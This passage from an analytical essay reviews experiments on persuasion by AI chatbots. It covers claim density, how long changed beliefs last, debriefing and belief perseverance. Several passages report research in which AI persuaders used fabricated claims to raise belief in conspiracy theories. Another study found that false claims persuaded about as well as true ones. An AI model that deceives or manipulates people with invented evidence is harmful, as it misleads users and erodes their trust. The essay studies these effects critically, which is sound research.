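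Both versions also treat evidence as a mediator, which requires the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the amount of evidence and the change in belief. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions, but not how much evidence it gave to people in the same arm. Methodologists including John Bullock, Donald Green, Shang Ha and Kosuke Imai have long warned that randomising the treatment does not make this assumption true.

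The conspiracy theory itself could easily affect both how much evidence the AI gives and how far belief falls. A participant who thinks the Moon landing was staged because the flag waved has given the AI something specific to rebut, and may drop the theory readily once the flag is explained. A participant who thinks that powerful people hide things has given it much less to rebut, and may be harder to persuade anyway. Suppose half of the participants are like the first and half like the second. The first half get one standard deviation more evidence than average and their belief falls by 15 points, while the second half get one standard deviation less and their belief falls by 5. In the analysis, each additional standard deviation of evidence would appear to lower belief by 5 points, even if the evidence had no effect and the theories caused the whole difference.

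The real estimates also look doubtful. According to the model, weaker rebuttals made the No Facts AI 11.07 points less persuasive. This was 69% of the total for all five groups of strategies, so the total was about 16 points. But the No Facts AI was only about 7 points less persuasive than the Baseline one. The model therefore implies that if both AIs had used the same strategies, the No Facts one would have been about 9 points *more* persuasive, which is hard to believe. More likely, the differences within each arm overstate the effect of evidence, or they are a poor guide to the much larger gap between No Facts and the Baseline. None of this affects the direct comparison of the two arms, which relies only on random assignment.

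Random assignment also gives better evidence about rapport than the near-zero figure in the table. The facts-only and Concise AIs both scored more than a standard deviation below the Baseline on rapport but reduced belief by about as much as the Baseline did. These comparisons could have missed a loss of several points in belief reduction, but they are valid even if the AI's friendliness varied with how easy people were to persuade.

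The finding on sources and experts seems to conflict with the finding that appeals to authority predicted failure in the billiard-ball experiments. This may be partly because *Just the Facts* rated the AI's first message, written before anyone could resist it, whereas Jones and colleagues coded whole conversations. The questions also differed, and a chatbot that can show the arithmetic has less need to cite an expert than one arguing about the temperature of burning steel.

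### More claims, more persuasion

The most striking result from transcripts concerns claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a British policy issue with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the control group. In the first two of the four studies, the AI moved it by an average of 13.9 points.

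The researchers counted claims with an automated system that extracted each checkable statement from a message and looked it up online. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. The debaters made only about 3, an estimate based on later coaching that increased the count by 1.6 claims, or 54%.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a detectable advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Words like "absolutely" couldn't explain the AI's advantage, since it used fewer of them than the human persuaders.

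The 89% is based on group averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, so it does not mean that counting claims would predict how much Ruth changes her mind. The fit was just as close among the human groups alone, but there seem to be only four: random laypeople, tournament winners, and the debaters before and after coaching. Four points would fit a straight line that closely by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also randomly assigned people to persuaders but did not assign the number of claims, and a persuader who knows more facts may also choose better ones and answer objections more quickly.

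*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, partly addressed this problem by comparing the prompts given to the AI. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, calculated the average number of claims and the average attitude for each one, and then related the two. Each prompt gets a similar mix of people, so this comparison can't show a false association just because the AI gives more facts to receptive people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the number of claims again predicted persuasion.

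Even so, the method shows only that the prompts had different effects. Suppose a prompt asking for facts yields 20 claims and moves opinion by 12 points, while a prompt asking for stories yields 5 claims and moves it by 8. Because the prompts were randomly assigned, we can attribute the 4-point difference to the choice of prompt. Attributing it to the 15 extra claims requires assuming that the prompts differed in no other way that affected opinion, but the stories may also have had an effect.

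### An AI at human speed

In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned some people to an AI with slower replies and shorter messages, to match the debaters. The models didn't keep to the requested length, so the researchers adjusted the request every day. For example, if messages had averaged 61 words halfway through the study and the goal was 51, they would ask for 41 from then on.

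The limits reduced the number of claims from about 37 to 12 and the persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), or roughly 30%. That made the AI about as persuasive as the debaters, who had by then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early does not explain why the AI lost its advantage.

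Because assignment was random, we can be confident that the limits caused the loss. But the limits cut words and claims together, and also made people wait a minute and a half for each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the limits mainly reduced information, because participants' ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who are less convinced will probably rate the arguments as weaker. In a later study on charitable giving, participants rated the AI above professional fundraisers on all 14 questions about what it had done. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

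The claim-density explanation also doesn't fit the numbers neatly. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so if claims explain the whole loss, each halving accounts for about 2.6 points. The coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, so the limited AI, with 12, should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. Instead, the two did about equally well, and the data rule out an AI advantage of more than 1.6 points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the short, slow replies made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to claims.

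The same rate helps reconcile this study with the Concise arm of *Just the Facts*, where the AI made about a third fewer claims without detectable loss. At 2.6 points per halving, the expected loss would be about 1.5 points, which that experiment was too small to detect.

### Many reasons, or a sign of knowledge

Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, it would not follow that people based their new beliefs on the arguments. Each claim may add another reason for the conclusion, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one reason that convinces a particular person. The list may instead work as a sign of knowledge or of a strong case, as detail did in earlier experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues mention all three possibilities and say their data can't distinguish between them.

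Extra claims add less and less to persuasion. This could happen because a persuader gives the best reasons first, or because ten facts are already enough to sound like an expert, so the pattern doesn't show whether people respond to the reasons or to apparent expertise. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), but this difference is ambiguous too. Knowledgeable people may have heard the reasons before, or they may be less inclined to defer to someone who sounds informed.

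False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. People may have reasoned from claims they couldn't check, such as those about invented laboratory tests for chemicals in the air, so these results don't show that they ignored the content.

To tell whether facts persuade people as reasons or as signs that the chatbot is knowledgeable, researchers would have to vary the number of claims and their relevance independently. One version of the billiard-ball chatbot could give Ruth two relevant facts, such as the height of Everest and the height of the bumps on a real ball. A second could add six more relevant facts, about the depths of ocean trenches and the heights of other mountain ranges. A third could instead add six equally precise facts about the Earth's mass,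 age and orbit. If the first version persuaded 40% of people and the other two each persuaded 55%, the extra facts would be persuading people because of their number or how learned they sound. If the third persuaded only 40% while the second still persuaded 55%, the relevance of the extra facts would matter, although people might still be using relevance to judge whether the chatbot is competent.

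Researchers could also give the facts one at a time in random order and ask for a new rating after each. If people are waiting for the one reason that answers their own doubt, someone worried about the Himalayas should change their rating when the chatbot scales down Everest, whether that fact comes second or seventh. If the facts only build an impression of expertise, the change in rating should depend on how many facts came before, not on which fact was just given. Asking for so many ratings might make people pay more attention than usual, so some participants should give only a final rating.

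*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether persuaded beliefs are based on the arguments given, because it uses a game in which the researchers know in advance which facts should change the listener's mind. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target has fixed preferences and lacks four facts about the proposals' effects. A target who learns only a particular two of these facts should choose the persuader's proposal, but one who learns all four should choose a different one. A persuader who reveals everything should therefore fail if the target reasons correctly.

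OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance at persuading a bot that responded only to information, unless o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, though the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suggest that people's cooperativeness and susceptibility to rhetoric gave o3 other ways to succeed. Transcripts of such a game would show whether the two decisive facts had come up before each person switched. If they had not, the person must have switched for some other reason, such as the persuader's manner, a wish to be agreeable or a mistake in adding up the benefits.

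## Whether the new belief lasts

Researchers can also wait and measure the belief again. If people who think through arguments form lasting beliefs, and people who respond to cues form short-lived ones, then whether a belief lasts is a clue to what it was based on. Several teams have done this with people persuaded by an AI, and their estimates of how much of the original effect remained range from about a seventh to all of it.

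### Why lasting beliefs are supposed to be thoughtful ones

The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people think carefully about the merits of a message, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's charm. In a 1995 review, Petty, Curtis Haugtvedt and Stephen Smith argued that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, are more resistant to counterarguments and predict behaviour better. Someone who thinks about an argument connects its conclusion with other things they know, and so has more ways to recall it later.

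The classic evidence covers fairly short periods. In an experiment Shelly Chaiken published in 1980, students read a message from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker, who gave two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, and the others responded to the speaker's likeability. About ten days later, those who had expected a discussion had kept more of their change of opinion. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) showed an advertisement for an answering machine to people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. Both groups liked the machine about equally at first, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of their good opinion. Researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, so that group may also have had better memories.

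Researchers who study AI have used the theory in reverse, inferring how a change happened from how long it lasted. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand took the lasting effect as a sign that participants had "seriously considered and internalized the AI's arguments". They acknowledged that the process was hard to confirm because every conversation mixed rational argument with social cues. Similarly, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that dialogues with an AI raised people's intellectual humility and that the gain was just as large 14 days later. The paper treats this as consistent with more than a passing activation of ideas.

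Even if the theory is right, the fact that a belief lasts is only weak evidence that it is based on the argument. Suppose that equal numbers of beliefs are initially based on arguments and on cues, and that 80% of those based on arguments last two months, compared with 40% of those based on cues. Then a third of the beliefs that last are still based on cues. Nobody has measured these percentages for conversations with an AI. Careful thought can also produce a belief that isn't based on the argument. Ruth might think hard about whether a chatbot could get a simple division wrong, decide that it couldn't, and take its word. Her belief would be based on testimony, but the theory would still predict that it lasts.

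### From two weeks to ten months

In their first study, Costello and colleagues had 774 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo, either about a conspiracy theory they believed or about a neutral topic. Conversations about the theory reduced belief by 16.8 points more than neutral ones did, and belief among the people who had them fell by about a fifth. The researchers measured belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable change. They estimated the change over two months at 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

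Political opinions have proved less stable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to the 4,055 people who had discussed policy issues with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

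Hackenburg and colleagues used this follow-up, for which they had not preregistered a plan, to examine the idea that persuasion fades faster when people think less about what they are told. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to evaluate its claims than the slower human persuaders did. If so, the AI's effect should have faded more. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, which seems to contradict the prediction, but the comparison is very imprecise. Dividing the intervals for the later effects by the immediate effects gives a range of about 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans. The survival of any effect is better evidence that people had not merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since, as the researchers also argue, people would probably not still be doing so months later.

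Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. They asked 375 people to discuss their most strongly held misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or chat with the AI about something else. Compared with the neutral-chat group, people who discussed their misconception with the AI believed it 36.6 points less immediately afterwards, 29.1 points less after ten days and 20.0 points less after two months, which is 55% of the initial difference.

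However, the people who had discussed their misconception changed little in those two months. Among participants who completed every survey, this group's average belief fell from 91 to 52 and then rose only to 57, so they kept 88% of their initial drop. Belief in the neutral-chat group fell from 85 to 75 over the same period, which accounts for about two thirds of the narrowing between the groups. People in the neutral-chat group may have looked the claim up. Their ratings may also have drifted down because the researchers had picked the claim each person rated highest.

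In Corbett and Tangen's study, average belief among people who completed every survey was 9.9 points lower with the AI than with the textbook passage at first, and 9.4 points lower two months later. Corbett and Tangen report that the AI's advantage had faded by then, and suggest that conversation may have made the correction feel clear and easy to process without prompting deeper thought. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but it had hardly shrunk, so there is little fading for their suggestion to explain.

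Two other, shorter follow-ups found no fading. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed women with low literacy in Delhi a 12-minute AI-generated video correcting ten false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility. The women had kept their gains three weeks later, but the researchers did not follow up the control group, so they can't tell how much belief would have changed without the video.

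Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong discuss scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative. A chatbot pushed them towards harsher judgements where their first rating was low and milder ones where it was high. The shifts remained after 14 to 16 days. Ratings drifting towards the middle of the scale could produce the same pattern, and the comparison scenarios could not reveal such drift because their average ratings were near the midpoint. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out.

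| Study | Topic | Time to follow-up | Return rate | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 86% | About all |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions about psychology | 2 months | 87% | 55% against the control group, 88% against people's own first ratings |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British politics | 1 month | – | 36% to 42% |
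| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | British politics | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | British politics | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 5% |
| Rani and colleagues | Women's health | 3 weeks | 97% | All, against people's own first ratings |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | 89% | All |

### Why the rates differ

Time alone can't explain these differences, since more than half of the effect on political opinions disappeared in one month while the effect on conspiracy theories survived two. Nor do the political effects seem to fade at a steady rate. If 40% of the effect survived each month, the AI's 12.9 points would after ten months have shrunk to

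12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 points.

The actual figure was 1.9. The two political studies used different issues and mostly different models, but the most likely explanation is that opinions revert quickly at first and then more slowly. This would happen if some people returned to their old view within weeks while others kept the new one permanently. A retained share of 40% could mean that everyone kept 40% of their change, or that 40% of people kept all of it.

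How long a new belief lasts probably depends a great deal on the topic. British voters hear about taxes and immigration all year, often from people who disagree with the chatbot, whereas few people hear new arguments that the Moon landing was staged. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories also addressed each participant's own reasons for believing them. Someone who has learned why the flag seemed to wave has lost a reason for the old belief and may not find another. A chatbot arguing about policy can add facts on one side while leaving a person's existing reasons in place, so the person may return to their old view after forgetting those facts.

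Prior belief and measurement also affect the figures. When firm believers' ratings drift down, the share retained depends heavily on the comparison used, as the 55% and 88% in the education study show. Asking the same question repeatedly may lead people to remember and repeat their last answer. Costello and colleagues asked after ten days and again at two months, while Hackenburg and colleagues went most of a year without asking. Dropout could bias the shares in either direction. In the education study, 20% of the neutral-chat group had left by two months, compared with 11% of those who discussed their misconception.

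So a higher share in one study than in another is very weak evidence of what the beliefs were based on. A better comparison would randomly assign people to persuasion with or without arguments and follow up both groups. But persuasion without arguments may have too small an effect to track. In *Just the Facts*, that effect was roughly 2.4 points after subtracting drift. If half of it faded, researchers would have to detect a change of 1.2 points, which would take thousands of participants.

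### Sound beliefs that fade and unsound ones that last

A belief based on an argument can fade, for example if Ruth forgets the figures but can still picture the Himalayas. She might also give it up because a friend makes a better argument against it. People who weigh political arguments carefully will hear many of them in ten months, so some of the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 may have come from people who were still responding to reasons.

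A belief can also last without having rested on the argument. People seldom reopen a question they regard as settled. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that merely repeating a statement makes it seem truer, so Ruth may become surer of "smoother" each time she tells the story at dinner. In experiments from the same decade, Abraham Tesser found that thinking about something for a few minutes often makes people's attitudes to it more extreme, even without new information. Ruth might also be won over by a compliment on Monday, then work out the calculation for herself on Thursday. Her belief would then last for a good reason, but one that played no part in persuading her.

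The videos in Delhi may be a case of a cue with a lasting effect. Rani and colleagues made two versions with the same Hindi script, one with a presenter who looked like a local health worker and one with a presenter who looked Western. On a scale from −1 to 1, the local presenter's advantage was 0.099 immediately afterwards, undetectable after two weeks, and 0.129 after three weeks. The pattern is erratic, but if the effect is real, women may have listened more closely to the local presenter, in which case the cue worked through the arguments. But closer listening should also have helped with plain medical facts, and the advantage at three weeks was much larger for beliefs that families enforce (0.192), such as that infertility is always the woman's fault, than for gaps in medical knowledge (0.041). This fits better with the idea that the presenter's standing in the community mattered.

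A message can become more persuasive over time. In an experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951), students read articles that the researchers attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the untrustworthy sources had risen. Psychologists call this rise the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the source, or stop connecting it with the message, sooner than they forget the message.

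Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect until Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1988) found that it appears reliably when people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after they have received the message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people saw the chatbot's instructions before talking to it, so a sleeper effect is less likely there. If a campaign were exposed a day after its chatbot had spoken to voters, the effect of the exposure on those voters might wear off.

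If belief rises as people forget a bad source, something in the message must be supporting that belief. It may be the argument or just the claim itself, which now feels like something they have always known.

### Forgotten evidence

Ruth may instead forget the calculation but still believe its conclusion. Alvin Goldman discusses a case like this in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. She still believes broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified because of how she acquired it. He thinks it would not be justified if she had read the same thing in an unreliable tabloid, even though her present state of mind would be the same.

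Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and that trying to do so would clutter their minds with things they no longer need. If they had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have few left. Harman therefore thinks it reasonable for people to keep such a belief until they have positive reason to think its grounds were bad.

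Whether Ruth's belief is still based on the calculation depends on the account of basing. On Moser's version of the causal account, her belief now has either no basis or a new one, such as trust in her own memory, because she is no longer aware that the calculation supports it. If it is enough that the calculation produced the belief and memory preserved it, the calculation is still the basis. On a doxastic account it is not, since she can't have an opinion about a calculation she has forgotten, although she may believe that she once had a good reason. A dispositional account could support either answer, because she can't lose a reason she no longer has, but she might still give up the belief if someone told her that the chatbot had used the wrong height for Everest.

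A person who was persuaded by an argument may be unable to produce it months later. Researchers who ask people for their arguments after such a delay therefore need to decide whether they are studying the original basis of the belief or its present one.

### A follow-up with reminders

At their follow-ups, Corbett and Tangen only asked participants to rate the misconceptions, so their results can't show whether people who kept the correction also remembered the arguments for it. A more telling study would have participants rate "smoother" again a month after the conversation, list any reasons they remembered, and try to pick out the chatbot's arguments from a list that included invented ones. Because asking people for reasons may remind them of those reasons, half the participants should rate the claim before the memory questions and half after.

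Researchers should randomly assign reminders rather than compare people who remember the argument with people who have forgotten it, because those who remember may simply have been more interested. One group would see the scaled height of Everest and the height of the bumps on a real ball, without being told where the figures came from. Another would read that an AI had argued for "smoother". A third would get both reminders, and a fourth would get neither. People who never had the conversation would get the same reminders, because a short argument can persuade someone who sees it for the first time.

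Suppose that without a reminder, the conversation's effect has faded from 30 points to 12. Suppose also that showing people the figures then raises belief by 14 points among those who had the conversation and by 5 among those who did not, while mentioning the AI raises it by 2 in both groups. The extra 9 points would suggest that the figures revived something people had taken from the conversation, and that the AI's word had mattered less. If mentioning the AI revived the belief and the figures did not, it would be more likely that the belief rested on the AI's testimony. Another group could see an irrelevant figure, such as the Earth's mass, to check that the original figures were not raising belief merely as a sign of expertise.

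In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested the effect of reminding people who had given a talk. Their students heard a talk in favour of leniency towards young offenders, attributed either to a judge or to a man with a shady past. Three weeks later the two speakers' effects had converged, but the judge was again more persuasive among students who were reminded of the speaker. Trust in the speaker could therefore still affect what students believed, but only if something brought him to mind. This means that a reminder shows what a belief can rest on afterwards, which may differ from what sustained it before the reminder.

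## Whether the new belief gives way to counterevidence

Besides reminding people of reasons they may have forgotten, researchers can take a reason away after the belief has formed, by telling people that something the AI said was false. On the dispositional account of basing, a belief should weaken when it loses the reason it rests on. This test has an advantage over ablation, because everyone hears the full argument and forms the belief in the ordinary way before the researchers change anything.

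### Evidence against a belief and evidence against its basis

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new evidence can count against a belief. Rebutting evidence is evidence that the belief is false. Ruth has some if she finds a physics textbook that gives "rougher" as the right answer. Undercutting evidence is evidence that a reason for the belief does not support it, for example because the reason is false or its source is unreliable. If Ruth learns that the chatbot made up its figure for the bumps on a billiard ball, the calculation no longer supports her belief, but she has not learned that the Earth would be rougher. Philosophers often reserve "undercutting" for evidence against the link between a reason and a conclusion, but showing that the reason is false also removes its support for anyone who was relying on it.

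Ruth's response to the textbook can't show what her belief is based on, because the textbook should lower her confidence whether she followed the calculation, took the chatbot's word or enjoyed the compliment. The news about the invented figure should matter mainly if she was relying on the calculation. Researchers could also undercut the chatbot's word by telling Ruth that it gets most physics questions wrong. But that would weaken the calculation too, since she trusted the chatbot for the measurements. Discrediting the source would leave an argument intact only if the argument needs no outside facts, like the one about the sourdough starter.

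### A correction that did everything at once

The experiments in which an AI talked people into conspiracy theories ended with a correction, because the researchers did not want anyone to leave with false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a newer version of their paper with a fourth study. Participants who had heard the case for a theory first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation, the first AI's instructions, and orders to find each false claim and rebut it in detail.

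In the first study, the case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, according to the newer version's figures. After the correction, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, it fell by 15.4 points after the correction and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had risen from 49 to 99 ended at 10 after the second AI explained that the trails behind aircraft are usually condensation.

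These beliefs were correctable, at least for a few minutes. But the correction discredited the first AI, retracted its claims and supplied new facts against the theory, so we can't tell which of these lowered belief. A rating taken between the written disclosure and the second conversation would have separated the effect of discrediting the AI from the effect of everything that followed, but the researchers didn't collect one.

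After the correction, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting point. Cancelling the effect of the first conversation should only have returned belief to that starting point, so something else produced the further fall. The new facts may have caused it. Participants may also have reasoned that a theory is probably weak if an AI has to invent evidence for it, or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

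We also can't attribute the other 13 points or so to the lost support. In the same study, a single conversation arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points among people whom nobody had first persuaded of it. So a second AI that ignored everything the first had said and just argued that the theory was false might have produced well over half of the 19.2-point fall.

In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory also talked with the correcting AI, and they stayed persuaded. If corrections worked mainly by destroying trust in the first AI, they should have weakened its effect whether it had argued for or against the theory. The correcting AI presumably agreed that most of the theories were false, so its own opinion and evidence would have reversed persuasion toward a theory and reinforced persuasion against it. But it may also have found fewer false claims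 to correct in the conversations against the theories, and so done less damage to trust.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists have often found that beliefs survive after the evidence for them is discredited, an effect they call belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates the unfamiliar task of distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then falsely told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random in advance. Participants understood this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given low scores.

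Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same for general beliefs. Stanford students read about two trainee firefighters, one who later succeeded and one who failed, and saw their answers to a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the one who chose risky options for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. Some students then learned that the researchers had made up the cases and assigned them at random. Finally, the students estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky.

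In the second of two experiments, the researchers also varied whether students wrote an explanation of the relationship before learning that the cases were fictitious. The table shows the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, so positive numbers mean that students associated success with risk.

| What happened after students read the cases | Cases favouring risk | Cases favouring caution | Gap between the groups | Share of gap remaining |
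|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 | 100% |
| Written explanation, then debriefing | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 | 67% |
| Debriefing only | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 | 48% |

About half of the gap survived the debriefing among students who had not written an explanation, and two thirds survived among those who had. Students also predicted the success of new trainees and the answers to new test questions. On these two measures, 73% and 84% of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 15% and 45% among those who had not. Each group had only ten students, so the percentages are rough, but writing an explanation made a significant difference when the researchers combined the three measures. No group wrote an explanation without being debriefed, so writing may have made the belief stronger in the first place, and not only harder to dislodge.

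Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories survived "virtually intact" in their first experiment, in which all the students who read the cases had to explain them. That is too strong, since between 57% and 71% of the gap remained, depending on the measure. Still, two fictitious cases are very little evidence, so it is striking that so much belief remained after they were discredited.

Retracted claims can also affect what people infer about an event. In an experiment Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but when asked what had caused the explosions or the thick smoke, many still blamed the paint and gas. This is the continued influence effect, which *Dialogues with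 AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) cites as a reason why simply correcting a false claim is not enough. A 2019 meta-analysis of the experiments by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections usually reduce the influence of misinformation without fully erasing it, as summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025).

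Other false beliefs give way almost completely. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants came to believe that an invented event had happened to them. Immediately after the researchers debriefed them, 6.8% still believed it, and three days later 8% did. In *Debriefing works* (2023), belief in fake news stories had fallen a week after a debriefing. People no longer believed most of the false memories that remained.

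The kind of debriefing may explain much of this difference. People who learn that researchers invented a news story or a childhood event also learn that it did not happen, so the debriefing rebuts the belief as well as undercutting it. The firefighter debriefing came close to pure undercutting. Researchers in the first experiment said they did not know the true relationship between risk and success, so students lost their evidence without learning that their conclusion was wrong. The topic may also matter, because it is easier to think of a reason why firefighters should be bold than to find independent support for an event that only a researcher has told you about.

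*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) found that standard debriefings often fail when the content is partisan. Belief returned to its original level when the researchers gave comprehensive corrections and required participants to affirm that the content was false. But people who have just had to call a claim false may avoid endorsing it a moment later even if they still believe it, and the researchers say further work should test whether the change is sincere and lasting. The same worry applies to the conspiracy experiments, where participants had to confirm, before giving their final rating, that they had probably been exposed to false claims.

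### Why a belief may survive

Students in the firefighter experiments didn't seem to keep their beliefs because they distrusted the retraction. They had reason to distrust it, since the researchers had just admitted lying to them, but they could describe the debriefing accurately afterwards and none voiced any suspicion of it. They said that the relationship they had examined simply seemed right, with or without the cases. One student warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite relationship, although students in the other group already had been.

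Anderson and colleagues thought that people had meanwhile come up with their own reasons for the belief. A student who read about a bold, successful firefighter might reflect that rescuing people takes courage, while one who read about a cautious firefighter might reflect that recklessness gets people killed. Both thoughts are plausible without the fictitious cases, so they continue to support the belief after the cases are discredited. In the first experiment, beliefs persisted more among students who had written down a general principle like these than among those who had only restated what the two firefighters chose. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, likewise suggest that a belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most easily.

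Two further findings fit this explanation. Ross and colleagues report that they usually eliminated people's mistaken beliefs about their own ability by also explaining the process of perseverance to them. People who know that they may have invented reasons to fit a false score have grounds to distrust those reasons. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023), having people write an explanation for the opposite claim makes the original belief less persistent.

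The warehouse fire experiment suggests a different mechanism. Once the report of paint and gas is retracted, readers have no explanation for the explosions, and they may prefer a discredited explanation to none. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied much less on the retracted report when evidence of arson gave them another explanation. Memory may matter too, since a question about thick smoke can remind readers of the oil paint but not of the correction.

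Keeping a belief after losing its evidence can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that poor evidence may lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism, or to recall better evidence that they had underrated. But their students ended up with opposite beliefs depending on which fictitious cases they read, and the beliefs can't both be right. Each student had looked for reasons on only one side. A student who realised this would also see that the other cases would have prompted equally plausible reasons for the opposite conclusion, and should become less confident.

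These explanations differ on what the belief rests on after the debriefing. If a student replaced the cases with a reason of her own, her belief may have rested on the cases until the debriefing or shortly before it, just as the reader's opinion of Neruda rested first on his politics and then on his Nobel Prize. If she merely failed to connect the debriefing with her belief, the belief may still rest on the cases. Either way, the belief's survival does not show that it was never based on the discredited evidence.

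A chatbot usually supplies an explanation along with its evidence. It may tell someone why a government would want to spray chemicals and describe laboratory tests that found them. If that person learns that the tests were invented, they still have the explanation of the motive. The firefighter experiments don't show whether an explanation people are given sustains a belief as well as one they write themselves.

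### A retraction in odds

We can calculate how far a belief should fall under different assumptions about its basis. Suppose Ruth starts out giving "smoother" a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. The chatbot confidently cites a study that measured the bumps on billiard balls, and the conversation doubles her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. She then learns that the study does not exist.

If the study did all the work, the retraction cancels the doubling and she returns to 50%. If the chatbot's confident manner did all the work, she should stay at 67%. If each contributed equally, each multiplied her odds by the square root of 2, because √2 × √2 = 2. Losing the study then leaves odds of √2 to 1, and a belief of

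√2 / (1 + √2) ≈ 59%.

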